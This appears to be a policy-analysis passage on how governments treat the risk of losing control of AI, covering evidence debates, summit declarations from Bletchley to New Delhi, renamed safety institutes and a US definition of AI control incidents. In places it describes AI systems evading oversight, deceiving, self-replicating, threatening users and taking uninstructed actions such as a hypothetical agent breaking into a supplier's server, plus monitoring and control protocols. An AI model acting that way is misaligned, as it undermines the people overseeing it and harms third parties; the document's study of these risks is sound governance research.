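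### Wait for evidence, or legislate to produce it?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues collect these and similar statements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

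Governments have good reasons to wait. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. A rule written for one generation of models can also burden the next without making it safer, and laws are hard to repeal. Ethics researchers face the same demand for evidence as safety researchers. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, dismissed rules against AI discrimination because there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem, which ethics researchers would dispute.

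Marginal risk is an awkward test for loss of control. It works well for weapons, because researchers can compare what people learn from a chatbot with what they learn from a search engine. But a search engine can't resist correction, so the baseline for loss of control is roughly zero and nearly all of the risk counts as marginal. Officials can learn from the test that the danger would be new, but not how large it would be.

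Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and nobody can collect data on a harm that has never happened. A regulator who waits for better evidence may wait indefinitely, because the companies that hold it have little reason to release it. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history doesn't show that the evidence on AI is already sufficient, but it is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay.

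Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They propose 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and records of any procedures for shutting a system down. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the UK and the US had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

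Casper and colleagues say the main drawback of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible". That may be true of a single form, but more paperwork doesn't necessarily give regulators more evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes information capture, in which companies gain control over regulatory decisions by submitting large amounts of complex material. An agency that receives thousands of pages from each developer may have to ask the developers to explain them. Outside assessors and whistleblower protection, both on the list of 15, would help with this and are probably more useful than additional company self-reports.

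After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues, much as Casper and colleagues do, that evidence should include modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. The report's example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The example shows that prediction can count as evidence, but it makes AI research look more mature than it is. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas the report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

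Their report also gives some support to the view that officials had considered reasons for ranking loss of control low. They found that the evidence for concern had grown between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, but described the effects seen so far as benign. They recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53, which includes several of these measures, took effect six months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so California's legal duties followed research without waiting for a major incident. SB 53 was also a lighter bill than SB 1047, so acting had fewer drawbacks than before.

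By late 2025, some people with opposing forecasts of AI's future agreed on much of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports mandatory transparency, independent audits, and preventing AI systems from controlling critical systems autonomously. The harder disagreement is over when governments should impose substantive limits on developers.

### Precaution and its limits

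The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for imposing such limits before the evidence is in. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on legal personhood for AI systems, gives three conditions for applying the principle as European law and bioethics understand it. The harm must be scientifically uncertain, it must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must be riskier than taking proportionate measures. Loss of control easily meets the first two. The third requires comparing the risk with the burden of the remedy, and experts dispute the size of the risk. A requirement to report incidents passes fairly easily because the burden is small, but it is unclear whether a moratorium on training larger models would pass.

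Precaution also needs a threshold, or it would apply to every conceivable danger. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer. If precautions apply above a certain probability, and nobody can tell whether a case exceeds it, the principle gives no clear instruction. Uuk and colleagues try to avoid this by grading evidence instead of estimating probabilities, but the result still depends on the raters. If officials took precautions against every "weakly plausible" property and ignored the speculative ones, stricter raters would have removed five of the six properties that qualified.

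A stronger version of the principle shifts the burden of proof to those who promote a technology, who must first show that its benefits justify its spread. Migineishvili and colleagues raise this version as an alternative to the approach of US state committees, which mostly took AI adoption for granted and asked how to manage its harms. If developers also had to prove that they could not lose control of a model, they would probably fail because, according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. For the most capable models, the requirement would in practice be a ban until the science improved. A legislature might want a ban, but it should debate the proposal as one rather than as a rule about evidence.

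Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to start with transparency laws and add binding rules once those laws have produced evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this is too slow if, as Amodei estimates, "powerful AI" is only one or two years away. California took about 15 months to get from the veto of SB 1047 to a transparency law in force, and any binding rule based on what developers disclose under that law would take longer.

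## Summit agendas from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments can mention loss of control in a summit declaration far more easily than in a law, because a declaration binds nobody and needs no threshold, agreed remedy or evidence that would stand up in court. They referred to the risk at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, but the declarations they adopted in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 did not mention it, although researchers kept publishing new experiments on it throughout this period. The difficulty of writing the risk into law is therefore unlikely to be the only reason governments have left it out.

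### Bletchley Park: a small meeting on frontier AI

The British government named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. Its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Four round tables on the first day covered the risks of misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the effects of using such models across society. The government limited attendance to 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly ones with advanced AI industries, according to Laura Caroli's *France’s AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

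Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and urged developers to plan to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

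The Bletchley Declaration mentions loss of control only in passing and does not explain what it means by issues of control. Its signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the concern is usually misuse. Loss of control also did not displace the concerns of ethics researchers. An earlier paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and accountability, all of which the signatories called critically important.

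The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but its ten words on control and alignment later appeared in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the preamble to a binding law.

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as participants. China was not among them, so practical cooperation on testing began without one of the two leading AI powers.

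The other lasting product was a "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which the UK government announced in a statement to Parliament. It was meant to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. It became the International AI Safety Report, the source of the definition of loss of control used here. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, the first full edition came out about a week before the Paris summit, and the second came out in the month of the New Delhi summit.

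### Seoul: the most explicit wording

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit. The UK government's announcement, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, kept safety first but added talks on innovation and on sharing the benefits of AI more equally. The name also changed to the AI Seoul Summit.

The leaders and ministers adopted separate texts, which the Australian Department of Industry published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In their declaration, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and did not mention control.

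Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific the next day. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and listed ways this might happen: getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. They also wanted to prevent the "misalignment" of highly capable agents. The word "propensity" matters because a model may be able to copy itself without ever tending to do so, and testing for either the ability or the tendency reveals little about the other.

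The ministers' statement counts as a definition on the four-level scale, because a reader can tell which behaviour falls under it and researchers could design tests for most of the items. It covers less than the full risk, since people could easily stop many attempts to evade oversight, and it leaves out passive loss of control. The ministers also wrote of "severe" risks where the Bletchley signatories had written "catastrophic".

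They also accepted that they needed more data on certain risks "at the same time as" they needed proactive measures against them. Casper and colleagues later made a similar argument for process rules that produce evidence. The United States signed this statement two months before NIST left loss of control out of its generative AI profile, so the same government applied a looser standard to a diplomatic text than to guidance that companies might follow.

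The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The agreed text is weaker, because it states an ambition to develop proposals but doesn't commit governments to developing any.

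China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are not listed as signatories in Seoul, where Mexico and New Zealand were new. Twenty-five countries signed both texts, so the sharper wording did not depend on a very different group of signatories.

### The companies' promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, made a separate set of promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR, which evaluates advanced models, quotes the main clauses in *Common Elements*, its comparison of company safety policies. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. In the most extreme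 case, according to a UK government press release, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that a model able to copy itself to outside servers is intolerable unless the company's monitoring reliably prevents the copying. If a new model can make such copies and the monitoring misses some of them in tests, the company has promised to halt. This goes further than anything the governments agreed on, and it would apply even to a model that never left the laboratory, whereas it is unclear whether European law would. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from home governments "as appropriate", so a company can comply by making only weak commitments, as it can under SB 53.

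Companies did follow up on their part of the Seoul agenda. They were due to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit, and CSIS reports that many had done so. By February 2025 more organisations had joined, according to the official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. This count measures activity, not compliance, since an updated framework can be weaker than the old one. In California, SB 53 has since made publishing a framework a legal duty.

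What the governments did is much harder to trace. The declaration leaders adopted in Paris contains neither thresholds for severe risk nor any reference to the plan to propose them.

### Paris: from safety to action

The ministers in Seoul were already calling the third meeting the "AI Action Summit". CSIS says "action" meant adopting AI, and describes President Emmanuel Macron's message as optimistic and focused on opportunity. France invited far more people than the UK had, and more than 1,000 came from over 100 countries. The programme dealt mainly with global governance, AI that serves the public interest, openness and trust, changes in work, and innovation and culture, according to Tech Policy Press's introduction to *Three Fallacies*, a speech that the American scholar Alondra Nelson gave at the Élysée Palace.

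France wanted the Paris summit to attract investment, and it announced commitments of more than €109 billion. According to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025), the organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by US-Chinese competition. France also promoted public benefit, and the founding members of a Public Interest AI Platform promised support for shared data, open models and technical help for countries with less capacity. Macron wanted less red tape but did not reject regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

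The final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of its signatories, is about access, jobs, energy and inequality. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives describing the AI the signatories want. They also praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". In their plans for what to do next, the only risk they named under trust and safety was to information integrity. They did not mention control, alignment or catastrophic harm.

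People in Paris discussed loss of control mostly at side events, not at the main summit. Around 100 side events took place over some ten days, and CSIS reports that some of them focused on loss of control. Bengio spoke at many. The companies that had just published safety frameworks did not present them on the summit stage, but used it to show new products.

### Two refusals and the reactions to Paris

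Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. China did, but the United States and the UK refused.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but a spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". Those questions could include loss of control, but the spokesperson did not name it. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. The UK still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, although that text offers no more clarity on global governance and does not mention national security.

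The United States gave no official reasons for its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the US objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the refusal had little to do with safety, which had almost disappeared from the text by then.

Vice President JD Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's view of the subject. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology, and that partnership with authoritarian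 regimes never pays off.

Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule serves the public or the company. That question is sensible for licences, which large firms can afford more easily than start-ups. It is a weaker objection to rules such as SB 53 that apply only to the largest developers, and it has no bearing on how likely an AI system is to escape control.

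The declaration dismayed safety campaigners. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it because it was vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS found that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Others were more troubled by Britain's refusal to sign. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it risked the UK's credibility on safe and ethical AI.

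Business groups were happier. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it had doubts about balancing environmental aims with the industry's energy needs. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for "a much-needed paradigm shift" in the conversation from safety to opportunity. Some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end, because the results were meagre and the UN and other bodies already worked on the same questions.

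### New Delhi: development and access

India, which had co-hosted the Paris meeting, called its own the AI Impact Summit and organised the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Oneindia reports over $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment and more than 500,000 visitors, a scale closer to a trade fair than to the 100-person meeting at Bletchley.

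India's main aim as host was to spread the benefits of AI. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, opens with a principle of welfare and happiness for all. The participants wanted affordable access to AI resources, more open-source applications, help with training workers, and shared research infrastructure. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many also hoped to find a way for middle powers to shape AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. Some who hoped for a real change in global governance left with mixed feelings.

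The words "safety", "risk", "harm", "control" and "alignment" do not appear in the declaration. The passage closest to these topics, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the roughly two-page text.

The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) first gave the total as 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave it as 91. The United States, the UK, China and Russia endorsed the declaration.

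India, the summit's host, knew about the issue that the declaration omitted. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, published the same month, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities". He described tests for dangerous capabilities, and commitments to act if a model passed them, as practical ways to reduce serious failures. For India and the Global South, he added, safety was closely tied to inclusion and to institutions prepared for AI. His idea of safety is broader than Bletchley's but leaves room for it, and the declaration includes neither idea.

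| Text | Endorsed by | Words on control and alignment | Words on severe harm | Place of safety | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The main subject | Mention |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity | None |
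| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment" | "severe risks" | The first of three themes | Definition |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None | One of seven adjectives, and praise for past summits | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations on the embassy's list | None | None | The word does not appear | None |

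### A wider membership

The most obvious explanation for the drift is that the summits grew, and many of the new participants had good reason to care more about access to AI than about losing control of it. A government without a frontier AI developer on its territory can do little to stop a model escaping from a laboratory in California, but cheaper computing power would help it directly. At the Paris summit, the UN Secretary-General said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI haves and have-nots.

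This explains the later summits' additions better than their omissions. According to the published lists, 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed in Paris and 26 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, with only Nigeria and Türkiye missing from the embassy's list. Almost all the original countries therefore accepted the omission of loss of control. Poorer countries had not resisted the subject earlier, either. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the passage on control at Bletchley and the longer one in Seoul.

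The two sets of priorities also fit easily into one document. The Bletchley signatories wrote about closing the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity a few paragraphs from their warning about catastrophic harm.

The number of governments attending may also matter, because when a declaration needs everyone's agreement, any government can object to a sentence. CSIS says that the larger attendance in Paris made consensus much harder. A few governments could have removed a passage on loss of control that most were willing to keep. The drafts would show whether anyone proposed such a passage and who opposed it.

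### Competition between states

Governments that see AI as a race have a motive to avoid anything that might slow them down. There was plenty of evidence of this view at the Paris summit. Vance promised to preserve American leadership. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced plans to mobilise €200 billion. France and India both used their summits to attract investment, and a host seeking investment is unlikely to open with a session on how people might lose control of AI.

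France had chosen the name "Action" for the Paris summit by May 2024, months before the American election, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which President Trump's return to office changed the agenda. The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement, so the silence on safety did not win its signature, though French diplomats may have softened earlier drafts in the hope of getting it.

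American influence is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi. The declaration there omits the Paris statement's references to gender equality and linguistic diversity, and it repeatedly states that everything in it is voluntary. The United States endorsed it. This fits the objections that CSIS reported, but India may have had its own reasons for wanting a short, uncontroversial text.

Competition better explains why a summit text would contain no duties than why it would not mention loss of control. Shared thresholds could have delayed a company's next model, but a sentence about issues of control would not have. The United States and China had both accepted such a sentence in 2023, when they were already rivals in AI. At most, a government might fear that its own regulators or campaigners would cite the sentence against it.

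### The host's choice

A summit's host chooses its name, themes and guest list. All three changed when the host changed, and so did the subject. The UK hosted one of the two summits that dealt with loss of control and co-hosted the other. This explanation also partly accounts for the first one, because France chose to invite over 100 countries and India chose to admit half a million visitors.

France and India both signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so they had already accepted that a model might evade human oversight. They then left the point out of the summits they hosted. Neither had publicly rejected it, so they most likely wanted to use a rare moment of world attention for something else. Baumgartner and Jones's theory would lead us to expect an issue to lose its place on the agenda after such a change of venue, even if nobody has refuted the case for it.

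This explanation has the best support of the three, but it is not conclusive. The host, the membership and the international climate all changed at about the same time, and four meetings are too few to separate their effects. It also does not fully explain why the guests agreed. The British government had put safety on the agenda in the first place, and it did not have to endorse a host's declaration that never mentioned the subject. Waning interest of the kind Downs described may be part of the reason, but interest cannot have waned everywhere, since the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both date from 2025.

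If governments had decided that the risk was less important, they did not explain why in the declarations, and the scientific report they had commissioned gave them little reason to think so. Its 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It keeps the chapter on loss of control and drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. The leaders' texts had moved the other way. A division of labour, with scientists dealing with frontier risks and leaders with development, could explain the difference. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report, which would be odd if leaders were relying on it to cover frontier risks.

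### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The government set out the summit's strategic direction in August 2026. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations with a budget of nearly six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

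The first statements of purpose for the 2027 Geneva summit resemble those of Paris and New Delhi more than those of Bletchley. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), by the news agency ANI, says the summit will focus on human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that he wanted everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI. He also wanted closer links between rules, science and practical uses. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

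Geneva could help distinguish between the explanations, because it will probably have as wide a membership as New Delhi but a different host. If its declaration includes loss of control, wide membership cannot have been the obstacle. The topic might still have returned more because of the events of 2026 than because of the Swiss. The British government is also pursuing a separate agreement on human control of AI, the proposed Manchester Compact, through the G20. Switzerland would not need to negotiate wording from scratch, since it signed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

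## The renaming of AI safety institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, at the Bletchley summit. A few days after the Paris summit, it replaced "Safety" in the name with "Security". The United States dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name four months later, and the international network of such bodies then did the same. For the most part, governments did not stop caring about loss of control when they dropped the word. British research on the subject continued under the new name, and the American centre helped write a definition of an AI control incident after its name had changed twice.

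### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

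The government dropped only two subjects by name, saying the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The press release does not mention loss of control. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute gave up little research on bias, and the statement about bias was mostly a political signal.

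Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come not only from malicious actors "but from the models themselves". He said that the full extent of these risks was still unknown, but that Britain must not ignore them and the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The House of Lords received the same text (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Yet in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the new name with the press release's list of misuses. The government therefore explained the name by the risk of misuse, while also making the institute responsible for risks from the models themselves.

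### The United States: from safety to standards

On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre stayed inside NIST, the standards agency, and would test models under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also compare American systems with foreign ones and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

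The centre's tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" allows for other risks, but someone must demonstrate them first, which is difficult for loss of control. NIST had applied much the same rule in July 2024, under President Biden, when it left "speculative risks" out of its generative AI profile. Lutnick asked the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. None of the centre's six tasks clearly covers an American model that hides its aims from its developer.

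Opinions differed on how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name.

Carvao's account of the stated purpose is more convincing, since fighting foreign regulation is hardly a safety task. But the renaming removed little on loss of control, because the old institute had not made it central to its guidance. NIST's earlier draft guidance for developers was about managing "misuse risks", with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Lutnick later called these same risks demonstrable.

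### The network and the "Super Intelligence" order

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI, the British institute that helped found the network, attributes the change to a shared commitment to "rigorous, evidence‑driven approaches". The new name may have made cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about what makes AI dangerous can still agree to measure it well. The members' practical work looks much the same. UK AISI reported that they met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up best practice for evaluations.

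The American centre got its third name in autumn 2026, when CAISI became CAISSI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

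*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the White House's explanation that the term "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so the official American term now applies even to a spam filter. Safety researchers use the word for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and many of the severe loss-of-control scenarios involve such a system. Anyone who repeats the count of federal AI documents will now have to search for both terms, and will find "super intelligence" in documents about ordinary software.

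| Change | What the government or network dropped | What it kept | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025: Safety to Security | "Safety" in the name; a focus on bias or freedom of speech | Model testing; by the minister's account, all existing work | The name reflects serious risks with security implications |
| US, June 2025: AI Safety Institute to CAISI | "Safety" in the name and in the list of tasks | Its place in NIST; voluntary testing | Ending "censorship and regulations" and supporting innovation |
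| International network, new name in use by 2026 | "Safety" and "Institutes" | Joint work on evaluation | A commitment to rigorous evidence |
| US, autumn 2026: CAISI to CAISSI | "AI" | All six tasks, nearly unchanged | The new term better captures the technology's capabilities |

### What the British institute did next

The clearest account of AISI's work on loss of control after February 2025 is a House of Lords Library briefing, which describes two relevant research teams. The control team designs and tests procedures meant to stop an AI system from undermining the people who oversee it. In one procedure, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour for a human auditor to examine. The alignment team funds research into training methods that make systems do what people intend, preferably with little human oversight, so that the methods still work as systems grow more capable. The government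 also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study emergency preparation for loss-of-control incidents, and RAND published the study five months after the renaming.

UK AISI's model testing also continued through the change of name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from evaluations that began in November 2023. According to the Lords Library, AISI had concluded by December 2025 that some capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. A partnership with Google DeepMind added research on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which might reveal an intention to deceive. The partnership also covers AI's effects on the economy, so the change to "security" did not limit the institute to weapons and crime.

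The institute dropped bias from its official remit but kept loss of control. How much of its effort went to loss of control is less clear. An institute can keep a team on its website while moving money and people elsewhere, so staff numbers and grants by subject, from before and after February 2025, would be better evidence than published research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them. That mission covers loss of control as well as misuse, and the word "security" appears only in the institute's name.

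### An American definition of a control incident

Most of the American centre's recent publications follow Lutnick's list. In 2026 it assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and in July it worked with AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and researchers measure it mainly to find out how much a model would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack.

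By contrast, October's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, defines an "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that break the limits their operator has set or undermine human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

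Suppose a company tells an agent to probe the company's network for weaknesses, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's server. If the agent did this unprompted, it would be a control incident. If it was following instructions that a criminal had planted on a web page, the break-in would be an ordinary attack, which the definition excludes. The cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers only attacks by outsiders.

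The American definition is much wider than the International AI Safety Report's, because it does not require that regaining control be difficult. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so it might cover the unwanted purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator. The guidance separately defines near misses as events that stopped short of a control incident but could easily have become one. Studying them could reveal weak safeguards before an incident occurs. The document reaches the level of definition on the scale used for laws and declarations. It advises developers to notify the government of incidents, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

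NIST had said in 2024 that it would add risks as evidence of them appeared. The October document could therefore be a considered response to new evidence or a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face three months earlier. The break-in probably mattered, but some of the work began before it. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on 14 May, two months before the break-in, which was held in response to a federal directive. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. American officials were already preparing for AI incidents of some kind, and the break-in may explain why they then wrote a document about agents that nobody had misused.

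### How MI5 raised the subject

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included loss of control in his annual account of threats to the country. In the passage the Lords Library quotes, he said MI5 needed to prepare for the possibility that autonomous AI might one day "evade human oversight and control". He said AI might never mean any harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

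McCallum, the head of MI5, thought he needed to defend himself in advance for raising loss of control. He mentioned the danger of hype and scaremongering, promised to choose his words carefully, and said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Bachrach and Baratz's theory of nondecisions implies that officials may keep quiet about a subject because colleagues would laugh at it. A junior official drafting a consumer protection rule would have had less standing than McCallum to raise loss of control and less reason to take the risk.

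Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, then quoted him in a question asking how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", and the Lords scheduled a short debate on it for 8 January 2026. The Library's briefing for the debate explained active and passive loss of control. It said that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss would become a significant risk.

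Baumgartner and Jones expect a neglected issue to advance in roughly this way, when people in a different venue understand it differently and their interest spreads. But McCallum's speech was only one source of interest. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, already had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, and Lord Fairfax might have asked a similar question without MI5. The debate also did not create any duty. The Library noted that Britain had no law specific to AI and that the government had given no date for the AI safety legislation it had promised.

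### Does a security frame miss failures of the system itself?

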